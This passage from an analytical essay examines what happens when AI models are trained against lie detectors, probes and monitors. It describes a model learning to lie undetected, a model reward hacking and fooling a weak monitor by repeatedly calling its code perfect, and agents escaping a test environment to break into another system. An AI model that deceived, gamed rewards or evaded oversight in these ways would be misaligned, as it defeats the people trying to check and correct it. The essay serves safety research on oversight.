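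P(lie preferred) = e^(reward for lie) / (e^(reward for lie) + e^(reward for truth))

This is about 73% for a lie the detector missed. For a lie it caught, the formula gives about 12%, although the paper's figure is 5%.

Cundy and Gleave compared two training algorithms. One of them, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the rejected answer less likely, using only answers already in the dataset.

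The other algorithm, GRPO, starts by training a reward model to predict the labeller's preferences. The language model then writes eight answers of its own to each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. It can therefore try answers that aren't in the dataset and learn which ones the reward model likes. GRPO also penalises the model for moving away from a reference model:

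objective = reward − β × divergence from the reference model

The divergence measures how much the probabilities of the model's answers have changed, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

To score the results, the researchers had GPT-4o read the trained models' answers to new questions, along with the background information, and decide whether each answer was deceptive. GPT-4o didn't use the detector's output, and its judgments weren't used in training. It agreed with human labels on 91 of 100 answers, and a review of the nine disagreements found that the humans were wrong in three. Those 100 answers came from the trained models, which matters because a grader that works on ordinary lies might fail on lies shaped by training.

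### The model that lied without detection

In one version of the experiment, the researchers set the threshold so that the detector caught 57% of the lies in the dataset. They then trained a model with GRPO, and 93 of its 100 test answers were lies, yet almost all of the 100 scored below the threshold. The table compares this model with two of the more honest models.

| Training algorithm | Detector's true positive rate during labelling | Lies among 100 answers |
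|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93 |
| GRPO | 95% | 8 |
| DPO | 82% | 15 |

The original Llama model lied in about 22% of its answers, so training with the weaker detector made it much less honest. An experimenter who scored the trained model with the same detector would have concluded that training had made it more honest.

GPT-4o's mistakes can't explain the gap between the two GRPO models. If GPT-4o misclassified 9% of lies and 9% of truthful answers, the usual correction would change the measured lying rates from 93% to about 102% and from 8% to about −1%. Neither result is possible, so GPT-4o's real error rates must differ somewhat from 9%, but one model still lied almost all the time and the other rarely did.

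The labels themselves favoured honesty. With a detector that catches 57% of lies, the labeller prefers the lie in only about 38% of pairs. The average reward for a lie like those in the dataset is

0.57 × (−1) + 0.43 × 2 = 0.29

which is well below the reward of 1 for telling the truth. A model that lied indiscriminately would therefore have done worse than an honest one. But a lie that the detector misses earns 2, and the trained model told almost nothing else. Experimenters who looked only at the average reward for lying would have expected training to make the model honest.

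The detector's scores were still somewhat useful, because many of the model's lies scored well above typical truthful answers, though below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught those lies but also raised more false alarms. To know that it needed lowering, the experimenters would have had to know that the old threshold had failed, and they couldn't learn that from the flags.

The detector would probably have helped less with the honest GRPO model. That model's answers scored very similarly to truthful answers in the dataset, so the scores might not have identified the 8 lies that remained.

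### What made the trained models honest

Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies. When the detector caught less than roughly 70–75% of lies, training with GRPO produced models that lied in over 85% of their answers. When it caught more than 90%, the models rarely lied, and this held for Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

They also consider DPO safer than GRPO. With DPO, the share of lies rose gradually as the detector got worse but stayed below 25% for realistic true positive rates. They attribute this to the DPO model never getting feedback on its own answers, so it can pick up the labeller's general preference for lies or truth but has little chance to learn which lies get past the detector. The 15% in the table fits this fairly well, since with that detector the labeller would prefer the lie in about 23% of pairs.

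Another condition is a strong penalty for moving away from an honest reference model. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, GRPO models trained with a penalty weight (β) below 0.05 told undetected lies about 90% of the time. As β increased, that rate fell towards zero. The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 90% of lies. For DPO, the penalty made no clear difference.

Finally, they recommend extra monitoring by something that wasn't involved in the labelling. GPT-4o did this in their own experiment, and without it they couldn't have told which of the other conditions worked.

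These conditions may be hard to meet outside the experiment. The detector caught 91% of lies at a false positive rate of about 1%, but researchers had trained it on the same kind of example. Cooney and colleagues found that a similar probe did little better than chance on the lies of models trained to deceive. Developers also often prefer algorithms like GRPO because these tend to produce better models. Cundy and Gleave note that developers of reasoning models use increasingly weak penalties.

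More capable models might need better detectors too. With a stronger reward model, trained on the exact rewards instead of the labeller's noisy choices, GRPO needed a more accurate detector to produce an honest model. About 90% of answers were lies when the detector caught 70% of lies, and close to 25% were still lies when it caught 88%.

These results come from one dataset and a simulated labeller that strongly prefers lies it doesn't recognise. Real labellers might not reward lies so heavily, and they would also care how useful an answer is, which this experiment didn't measure. The threshold at which GRPO models turned deceptive probably depends on such details.

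In a variation, the detector's label was final for every answer it flagged, as in the 650-answer example, and no expensive labeller reviewed those answers. This would save about 48,600 expensive labels in a typical setup, and GRPO produced similar results as long as the detector caught less than 90% of lies. But deception rose again when the threshold was low enough to catch 90–100%. A threshold that low also flags many truthful answers, and the researchers suggest that these false alarms gave the model extra information about the detector. The results are preliminary, but they're a reason for caution about lowering the threshold just to catch more lies.

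### Rewards from a frozen copy of the model

A later experiment had a better outcome. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, used probes to train Gemma 3 12B to hallucinate less. Hallucinations are false claims that a model presents as fact, whether or not it internally represents them as false.

They had the model write long answers to about 20,000 factual prompts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out nearly 5 million checkable claims, checked them using web search, and found about 23% unsupported. The researchers used these labels to train one pair of probes to find claims that were probably false. They trained another pair to predict whether Gemini would accept an attempt to correct or withdraw such a claim.

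During training, the model wrote answers and the first pair of probes flagged suspicious claims. The model could keep, correct or withdraw each flagged claim. A frozen copy of the original model then processed what the model had written, and a reward probe scored the copy's activations. That score was the main part of the reward. Using Gemini with web search instead would have cost at least $344,000 for the first 300 training steps, compared with about $3,800 for the probes, so developers have a strong incentive to use internal evidence this way.

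The headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations on 999 test prompts. This includes the effects of running the probes while the model answers and of letting the model write 32 attempts at each fix so that the reward probes can help choose the best. The table breaks down the reduction, averaged over three training runs.

| Stage | Hallucinations per answer | Cumulative reduction |
|---|---|---|
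| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10% |
| With fixes inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 45% |
| After subtracting the claims it fixed, net of new harm | 7.4 | 58% |

The largest part, 35 percentage points, comes from inserting fixes into the answer while the model is still writing, which leads it to make fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. But this mostly works without any training. Inserting fixes from the original model reduced hallucinations by about 26%, or about 31% counting the claims it successfully fixed. So more than half of the headline figure doesn't depend on training the model with probes. The trained model's own answers improve by only 10% when the probes aren't running.

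Training made the model much better at fixing its mistakes. Without inserted fixes or multiple attempts, the share of correctly flagged claims that it successfully corrected or withdrew rose from about 17% to 52%.

### Who checked the answers

Gemini 2.5 Pro, not the probes, graded the test answers. It extracted the claims, checked them with web search, and judged the model's attempts to fix them. The main result therefore avoids the most serious circularity, because Gemini could find hallucinations that the probes had missed. The probes caught only 56% of the hallucinations in the trained model's answers, and the model failed to deal properly with 42% of the ones they caught, even with 32 attempts at each fix.

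Gemini isn't fully independent of the training, though, because it also labelled the probes' training examples, using the same prompts and search tools. Suppose Gemini wrongly rejects some true claims about obscure court cases. The probes would learn to flag such claims, the model would learn to withdraw them, and Gemini would then count their absence as an improvement. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that most labels are consistent "by construction". They manually checked more than 500 examples from the labelling and grading, which is reassuring, but their description of these checks gives no error rate. A fact-checker that hadn't labelled any of the training data would provide a better test.

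Training also made the model give up more true claims, which the headline figure of 58% doesn't show separately. The original model kept between 29% and 44% of the true claims that the probes wrongly flagged, depending on the run. After training, it kept almost none. This is unsurprising, because the training rewarded good corrections and withdrawals but not keeping true claims. The effect is fairly small because each answer had about one wrongly flagged claim and more than five correctly flagged ones, and the 58% already subtracts the lost true claims. But the model has learned to defer to the probes almost every time, much like an overseer who never overrules them.

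### What the frozen copy prevents

A model that could change the activations a probe reads might earn a higher reward without writing better answers. The frozen copy prevents this, because the model in training can affect the reward only through its text. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's web article about the experiment, also claims that changing behaviour turned out to be "far easier than changing representations". Its evidence is that the reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's own activations as on the frozen copy's. Whichever activations were used to choose among attempted fixes, the model corrected about 23% of the caught hallucinations and withdrew about a third.

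This is good evidence that the probes remained useful after training. But it doesn't show which kind of change is easier. The probes read another copy of the model, so training didn't reward the model for changing its own representations. An experiment would have to reward both kinds of change to compare them.

A frozen copy also can't prevent a model from writing misleading text that scores well. Cundy and Gleave's detector used the original model's activations too, but one of their GRPO models still learned to lie without triggering it. So the frozen copy can't fully explain Goodfire's better result.

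The difference in incentives between the two experiments probably matters more. Cundy and Gleave's labeller preferred an undetected lie to the truth, so a model could gain by deceiving it. Prasad and colleagues had no labeller that preferred false claims, and their probes were used to detect successful fixes. A convincing but false correction could still earn a high reward, but it earned no extra reward for being false. No experiment has yet varied the incentives and the frozen copy separately, so this explanation is a guess. Prasad and colleagues say that further training could still teach the model to evade the probes, and Goodfire calls the experiment "only a first data point".

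A weak reward can cause harm whether it comes from text or from a model's activations. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers trained the model on text ratings from a language-model judge, and the trained model hallucinated more. They blame the judge's poor ability to tell good fixes from bad ones. But a reward from activations may also deprive researchers of a tool they need to check the model.

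### Higher internal reward without better results

An internal reward can go wrong even if nobody trains the model. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) is named after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The study used a model called Octo-Base to control a simulated robot. Some of the model's sparse autoencoder features tracked the stage of a task, and in a small pilot they were also associated with success.

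The researchers turned these features into a reward. They generated several candidate sequences of actions and had the robot carry out the one with the highest reward. The selected sequences had much higher reward than randomly chosen ones, but the robot succeeded in only one of four test cases, the same as with random choices or random features. Without the selection step, the researchers' own method of generating actions succeeded in three cases, and the original controller succeeded in all four.

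With only four cases, the difference between one success and three could easily be chance. The original controller also had a perfect score, so no other controller could have done better. But the study shows that a feature can be associated with success and still be a poor guide for choosing actions. The same problem could affect developers who choose between finished models by their probe scores, even if they never use those scores in training.

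### The most forbidden technique

Many AI safety researchers think developers should not train on internal evidence at all. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes two influential versions of this argument, then defends an exception.

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In his words, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "The Most Forbidden Technique" in 2025. He says developers should train only on a model's output, not on what an interpretability technique reveals about how the model produced it. He argues that training on those findings teaches the model to defeat the technique, so developers would lose the ability to see what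 the model is doing when they need it most.

Developers can break this rule by accident if they train on the verdicts of an overseer who consulted a probe.

Cundy and Gleave's deceptive model clearly illustrates the problem. Their honest models show that the good effect of training can be larger than the bad one, which is consistent with Yudkowsky's claim that training pushes partly in each direction. The rule therefore looks too strict if the only aim is a more honest model. Mowshowitz's concern about losing the ability to check is harder to answer. Cundy and Gleave identified the honest GRPO model using an independent grader, but developers often rely on a probe because they have no such grader.

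### Separating beliefs from rewards

Byrnes agrees that training language models on interpretability in the straightforward way is almost certainly a bad idea, at least until the tools are good enough to catch every bad thought. But he thinks the human brain does something similar without the same obvious problem. People can feel bad because they believe a friend is suffering, even when they can't see or hear the friend. He infers that the brain's reward system responds to what is happening inside the brain's model of the world.

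He explains the difference by separating beliefs from desires. Learning to predict the world changes a person's beliefs, while rewards change what the person wants. In his simplified account, the desire system evaluates how good a thought or plan from the belief system is. An interpretability system could read the beliefs and use them to set the reward. The reward would change the desires but wouldn't directly change the beliefs, so training would put no direct pressure on the beliefs to become misleading. Language models don't have this separation, because training can change all of their representations together.

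On 13 February 2026, Byrnes added a correction. Suppose a probe penalises deception, and the system already has two deceptive plans, one that triggers the probe and one that doesn't. Learning to predict the world gives the system no reason to invent or favour the undetected plan. But if it happens to carry out that plan, it avoids the penalty, and the reward makes it more likely to repeat it. A plan that only partly avoids detection could also earn some reward, and the system could improve on it step by step. Byrnes still considers the approach much less obviously doomed than training a language model directly, because the reward can't freely reshape the system's beliefs. He doesn't claim it will work, and notes that human social instincts often fail to make people behave well.

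The correction also seems to apply to frozen copies. A reward can't change the frozen model's representations, just as it can't directly change the beliefs in Byrnes's account. But if the model being trained tries many answers, it may find some that the probe wrongly approves, and training will then make those answers more common. Cundy and Gleave's deceptive GRPO model may have learned to lie undetected this way.

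A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested applying rewards from interpretability only to the parts of a model responsible for its desires. Nobody knows whether language models have such parts, or whether developers could create them without making the models less capable. For now, the exception Byrnes defends is a research direction rather than a usable method.

The Alignment Forum essay *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes a more immediate safeguard, which is to allow training on interpretability only as the last stage, with no training for new capabilities during or after it. Developers would run their safety evaluations on the version from before that stage and trust the new version no more than the old one. This would keep the training from affecting the evaluation, but the evaluation wouldn't detect any harm the training did. For example, testing Cundy and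 Gleave's original model would not have shown that training could make it lie in almost every answer.

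## Keeping some internal evidence out of the protocol

Cundy and Gleave could tell their honest models from the deceptive one because GPT-4o had no part in training. Experimenters can try to do the same with internal evidence by giving the overseer one probe and reserving another to score the result. The second probe is a held-out measure if no overseer saw its readings, no training used them and no design choice depended on them.

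A measure that is held out for one experiment may not be held out for the next. If the experimenters don't read the second probe until all the verdicts are final, it is held out for that experiment. If they then use what they read to rewrite the debate instructions, it is no longer held out for tests of the new instructions.

### Uses that fall short of training

The definition is easy to apply when a probe's score goes straight into a reward, but harder when people only use the probe to make decisions.

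Suppose the experimenters want to spend the overseer's time on lies. They run a pilot on the 1,000 questions from the earlier example and keep the 350 whose answers the probe flagged. If the advisor answers the same way again, 320 of the 350 answers are lies, but the 80 lies that the probe missed are left out. The probe now flags every answer, so it can't be used to score the result. Independent labels can, because nobody used them to choose the questions, but they only measure how well overseers recognise lies that the probe catches. If overseers recognise 70% of those lies and 30% of the ones the probe misses, they will catch 70% of lies in the experiment but would catch only 62% on the full set.

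Developers can also use a probe to select a model. They save copies of a model at intervals during training, known as checkpoints, and might keep the one with the fewest flags from the probe. Even if the probe's score was never used in a reward, they can't then take the low score at face value, because they chose the checkpoint for it.

Stopping a training run is harder to classify. Suppose developers do 100 runs, 20 of which are producing deceptive models. A probe flags 16 of those 20 and, wrongly, 4 of the other 80. The developers stop every flagged run, which leaves 76 good models and 4 deceptive ones. This cuts the share of deceptive models from 20% to 5%, so it is a sensible use of a probe. But the developers can't run the same probe on the 80 remaining models and count the absence of flags as a second piece of evidence.

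Restarting training makes this worse. Suppose a training method always produces deceptive models, and the probe misses one in five of them at random. Developers who restart after every alarm will need five attempts on average to get a model that passes. A good method would also eventually produce a model that passes, so a pass provides no information about the method unless the developers also report how many attempts they discarded.

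The last case is an audit that leads to retraining. Auditors find signs of a hidden aim in a model's activations, and the developers change the training data and start again. One forum commenter ranks such responses by how much pressure they put on a model to hide its thinking. Putting the detector's score in the training objective applies the most pressure. Adjusting the training by trial and error until the detector stops flagging the model applies somewhat less, and working out what went wrong and fixing that applies less still. Halting everything and looking for a different kind of AI applies the least. The commenter accepts some pressure because there's little point in building a detector that nobody acts on.

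This ranking seems right, partly because a team that fixes a cause can check that cause separately from the readings. When Anthropic's NLA suggested that Opus 4.6 had inferred a user was Russian, the researchers found mismatched training data that anyone could inspect without the NLA. A team that keeps changing the data until the readings improve has no such check. Either approach, though, means the audit tool is no longer held out for the retrained model. The commenter would train on almost none of the available techniques, tune against some of them, and reserve the best for warning of problems.

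### How much selection flatters the winner

Selection exaggerates results even when nobody intends it to. Suppose a team compares 20 equally good protocols and measures the accuracy of each with a standard error of 2 percentage points, which is about what 600 answers per protocol give when overseers are right 60% of the time. The scores scatter around the true value by chance, and the team keeps the protocol with the highest score.

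On average, the highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve lies 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The winner will therefore appear about 3.7 points better than average (1.87 × 2), although it is no better at all. There is also a 37% chance that at least one of the 20 appears 4 or more points better. The apparent advantage grows slowly with the number of candidates:

| Equally good protocols compared | Average apparent lead of the best one |
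|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 points |

If the protocols really differ, choosing the one with the best score is still worthwhile. Suppose their true accuracies also vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The top scorer of 20 will appear about 5.3 points above average, but its true advantage will be about 2.6, so half of the apparent gain will disappear when the team measures it again.

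Measuring the winner again on fresh answers removes this error if it comes from chance, but not if the team selected a protocol whose lies the probe is worse at detecting. Suppose the advisor lies in 40% of its answers under all 20 protocols, but the probe's true positive rate varies between protocols with a standard deviation of 5 points, perhaps because some formats encourage wording that the probe handles badly. The flagged share then varies with a standard deviation of 2 points (40% of 5), even with unlimited answers. The lowest flagged share will be about 3.7 points below the average, and the usual correction for error rates will turn it into an estimate of 35% deception instead of 40%, on fresh answers as well as the original ones.

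A held-out probe would give the right figure if its errors were independent of the first probe's. Detectors often share errors, as the whooping cough tests did, so a held-out probe would probably recover only part of the difference.

### Training against one detector can damage another

A probe that meets the whole definition can still stop working, because training changes the model that the probe reads. In July 2026, Aether Research, an AI safety research group, measured how often this happens. Its researchers trained a model against one detector at a time and measured the effect on other detectors kept out of the training. They call this effect feedback spillover, a term from earlier work.

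The model, Qwen3-8B, wrote short programs and earned reward when they passed a public test, so it could cheat by writing code that just returned the expected answer. This is a form of reward hacking, earning reward by exploiting how a task is scored. Runs in which the model stayed honest levelled off at a success rate of about 60%, so cheating would earn more reward if nothing penalised it.

A detector gave each answer a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and the researchers multiplied that score by a weight and subtracted the result from the reward as a penalty. With a weight of 1, a successful hack that scored 0.9 earned a reward of about 0.1, while one that scored 0.2 earned about 0.8. In some runs they set the weight to 0.5 or raised it gradually from zero, because they wanted the model to discover hacking.

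There were six detectors:

- The weak monitor was Claude Haiku 3, which read the model's output. Its AUROC on example hacks was 0.9. A second version also read the chain of thought.
- The strong monitor was a DeepSeek chat model with an AUROC of 0.99. It had the same two versions.
- One probe looked for deception in general.
- The other probe looked for reward hacking on these particular problems. The researchers had fitted it to honest and hacked solutions written by people.

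Both probes read a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text and a follow-up question about reward hacking. As in Goodfire's experiment, the trained model could affect the probes only through what it wrote.

In the control runs, the researchers applied no penalty, but most detectors still got slightly worse, probably because the answers changed as the model hacked more. The researchers subtracted this loss from the results of the other runs.

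### Evasion and degradation

To measure how well a detector separates hacks from honest code, the researchers used d′, which appeared earlier as a measure of an overseer's ability to recognise lies. Here it is the gap between the average suspicion score of hacks and that of honest code, in standard deviations:

d′ = (mean score of hacks − mean score of honest code) / standard deviation

If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, d′ is √2 × z(AUROC), so it is the AUROC on a different scale. A d′ of 0 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.5.

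A model has evaded a detector if its hacks now get lower scores, so that a threshold set before training misses more of them. A detector has degraded if it has become worse at telling hacks from honest code. The invented figures below show why one can happen without the other. The standard deviation is 0.05 throughout, and the detector flags anything above 0.7.

| | Mean score, hacks | Mean score, honest code | d′ | Hacks flagged | Honest code flagged |
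|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.80 | 0.60 | 4 | 98% | 2% |
| Evaded | 0.60 | 0.40 | 4 | 2% | 0% |
| Degraded | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1 | 98% | 84% |

Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would fully restore the detector in the second row, but no threshold would fix the one in the third. An experimenter who looked only at how many answers each detector flags would think the model was honest when using the evaded detector and very dishonest when using the degraded one.

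### What happened to the held-out detectors

One run shows that a held-out detector can fail badly. The researchers trained the model against the version of the weak monitor that reads the chain of thought, and the model learned to repeat, hundreds of times, that its code was perfect and excellent. This fooled the weak monitor, whose suspicion of hacks fell to zero.

The strong monitor, which nobody had trained against, wasn't fooled in the same way and kept rating the hacks as suspicious. But the model also boasted about its honest code, and the strong monitor began rating that code as suspicious too. For the version that reads the chain of thought, d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25 and AUROC from 0.996 to 0.810.

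On the bell-curve assumption, the drop to an AUROC of 0.810 means that a detector allowing false alarms on 1% of honest code would catch about 14% of hacks, down from about 92%. Both probes did worse still, because they began to flag everything as suspicious and could no longer separate hacks from honest code at all.

Across the runs, the effects depended on which detector the researchers had trained against:

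- Training against the strong monitor seemed to make most of the other detectors better at separating hacks from honest code. The model also found this monitor very hard to evade.
- Training against the weak monitor seemed to degrade the probes. Evasion also carried over between the monitor's two versions.
- Training against a probe degraded all the language-model monitors quite strongly, perhaps more than it degraded the other probe, though the margins of error were wide.

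The second result is the most relevant to oversight experiments. A weak monitor that reads text and determines the reward is much like a weak overseer whose verdicts train the advisor, and the probes correspond to an outcome measure kept out of the protocol. The probes played no part in the reward, but training still damaged them, so experimenters couldn't rely on error rates measured before training.

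The researchers found that evasion was more closely linked between detectors than degradation was, which suggests that a held-out detector that fails will often need only a new threshold and will less often be useless. They aren't sure how seriously to take this finding. Setting a new threshold also requires known hacks from after training, which are easy to obtain when the hack is a program that returns a fixed answer but much harder when it is a lie about what a model believes.

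The evidence is limited in other ways. The researchers trained one small model a few dozen times on one task, and they advise against trusting any individual figure. When the model fooled the strong monitor slightly, which often meant a score of 0.9 instead of 1.0, it tended to fool the weaker ones more. Any claim about a model that thoroughly fools the strong monitor is therefore an extrapolation. In some conditions, the detector in the reward degraded less than the detectors outside it, and the researchers can't explain why. They also say they couldn't have predicted even the direction of the spillover between probes and monitors.

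They think a company that trains against language-model monitors and evaluates with probes will often be fine, but they want it to have some theoretical or experimental reason to expect this before it relies on the probes. They also found that detectors usually degraded gradually. A developer who reads the held-out detector a few times during training therefore has a better chance of noticing the degradation than one who waits until the end. But each reading also tempts the developer to adjust the training until the detector's results look better, which amounts to using the detector to guide the design.

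### Should interpretability be a test set?

Some researchers want the whole field to follow the rule about held-out measures and use interpretability only to test models. Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that developers need to keep at least one test of what a model is really thinking out of training, and that they should avoid training on anything similar to it. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed with the stronger versions of this view in a 2026 exchange on LessWrong. The exchange followed criticism of Goodfire, the company behind *Features as Rewards*.

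Nanda wants more research on training with internal evidence, but leaves open whether companies should use it on their most advanced models. Some goals may be much easier to specify with internal evidence, such as getting a model to behave well for the right reasons and not only because it thinks someone is watching. He also thinks critics are holding this research to an unfair standard, because all training optimizes for some imperfect measure of what developers want. By convention, training on behaviour is acceptable but training on the chain of thought isn't. Nanda sees no basic reason to rule out training on internals, and thinks whether to do it depends on facts that nobody has established.

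One critic replied that the standard isn't arbitrary, because it follows the order in which a model produces an answer. If developers train on behaviour, they can still check the reasoning that led to it, and if the reasoning becomes unreliable, they can check the activations. But if they train on the activations and the warning signs disappear, they have no earlier stage to check, and the obvious explanation is that the model has learned to hide those signs.

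Nanda answered that there are many ways to use a model's internals. If training breaks linear probes, non-linear probes might still work, as might activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations. A probe for a different concept might also still work. On this view, developers could train on one internal technique and hold out another.

Aether's results are a problem for both sides. Training against one probe also damaged other detectors, including ones that read only text, so a detector that uses a different technique isn't necessarily safe from this effect. But training against a text monitor damaged the probes too, so developers can lose internal evidence without ever training on it, and a ban on training with internals wouldn't protect the test set by itself.

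Nanda also doubts that there is much of a test set to protect yet. He doesn't trust any existing lie detector, and the evidence from Cooney and colleagues supports him on this. Anthropic had only recently begun to mention interpretability in its system cards, the documents that companies publish about a model's safety testing. He considers those uses experimental and thinks no safety conclusion depends on them. This weakens the case against using today's probes in training, since developers would lose little if those probes broke. His argument is weaker if training on today's probes also damages the better tools that might replace them.

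Most of the disagreement is about whether training against a probe would make the model hard to probe, and Nanda says he doesn't know. He suspects that developers who train against a fixed probe could fit a new one afterwards. He worries more about refitting the probe every 100 training steps or so, because the model would then face pressure to become hard to probe in general. Another participant thought that each refit carries roughly the same risk as the last, so a developer willing to accept the first should accept the next. Nanda replied that the pressure builds up and would eventually stop probes from working.

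They also disagreed about reinforcement learning. Nanda is somewhat less worried when the probe only contributes to a reward, because training then can't use the probe's exact mathematics to evade it. A commenter expected the opposite: training through the probe's mathematics would mostly defeat that one probe, while a reward would teach the model a way of thinking that escapes other probes too. Aether used rewards and found that evasion did carry over to other probes, but it had no runs that trained through the probe's mathematics, so its results can't show which method is worse.

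The critics' most practical argument is about the burden of proof. One of them expects companies to adopt any technique that seems to solve a commercially important problem such as reward hacking, and to assume it causes no concealment until someone shows otherwise. Nanda thinks outside researchers could easily run the necessary tests, but they would have to show that the technique fails at its job or breaks something useful. He also doubted that companies would adopt such a technique soon, since it would complicate their training systems. Others in the discussion thought it would take only a few days of engineering, and he conceded that using a probe as part of a reward would be less trouble than he had first suggested.

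### What developers withhold from training

The clearest rule among developers for withholding evidence concerns the chain of thought, which is text the model writes and so isn't internal evidence in the sense used here. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that developers produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's "aspirational north star" is for this documentation to be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power.

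The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that, under OpenAI's guidelines, the automated graders that score a model's work during training should not have access to its chain of thought. The outline in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* has the same rule under the heading "Prevent training on chain-of-thought". A grader with access to the reasoning may reward the model for reasoning that looks innocent, and the same concern applies to probes.

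The guidelines also recommend tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, and setting thresholds that block a run from continuing. As in the stopping case, such a threshold may keep bad runs from going ahead, but a run that passes has a low reading partly because the developers required one.

Companies have accidentally broken the rule about chain of thought. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* examines several such lapses in the training of its recent models and presents evidence that they didn't damage the company's ability to monitor the models. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Redwood was harsher about Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate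 processes*, which points out that misleading reasoning could make deliberate misbehaviour look like a mistake and leave people with the wrong picture of the current models.

These lapses matter for internal evidence because a chain of thought is easier to keep track of than a probe's influence. The chain of thought is a marked-off piece of text, and the rule is that the grader doesn't read it. A probe can influence training through a labeller who saw its score or a manager who used the score to choose between two checkpoints, and hiding the chain of thought from graders prevents neither.

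OpenAI uses activation probes heavily while it trains its models. In OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), they are "Layer 0" of a system whose higher layers include a model that reviews suspicious activity and agents that investigate it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) explains that the probes check every token a model produces and pass possible problems to the higher layers. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, the responsible teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. This use of probes goes beyond detecting misuse, which in Nanda's view was the only thing internals had so far proved important for.

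The overseer uses these probes, and they can stop a run, so they aren't held out for the models that finish the run, even if no reward includes their scores. OpenAI does see a separate problem in monitoring models without giving them an incentive to hide, and a pause after an alert puts much less pressure on a model than a reward would.

The same distinction helps in judging OpenAI's evidence that the system works. OpenAI tested the new monitoring on a replay of the July attack, in which its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had expanded the system because of this attack and knew what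 the system had to catch. A fairer test came in September, when a model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured part of the network and the system flagged it within 15 minutes. In both cases the whole system raised the alarm, so neither shows how much the probes contributed.

Outside assessors could withhold a measure more reliably than a developer can, since they can keep their tests private until training ends. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside assessors in November 2026. One of them, METR, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within the agreed scope. It may find failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed.

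Another is Goodfire, which will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. It will mainly work on monitoring training runs, debugging and alignment, and its findings will go primarily to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the models. That could well make the models safer, but because Goodfire's readings will shape the next model, OpenAI would need some other measure to check the result independently.

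The temptation to use internal evidence this way will probably grow. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that more capable base models and some architecture changes let models reason more without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what they write. OpenAI calls these imperfect signs, but expects the chain of thought to become harder to monitor as models improve. If it does, developers will need activations for more of their everyday monitoring, and it will be harder to keep any of that evidence out of their decisions.
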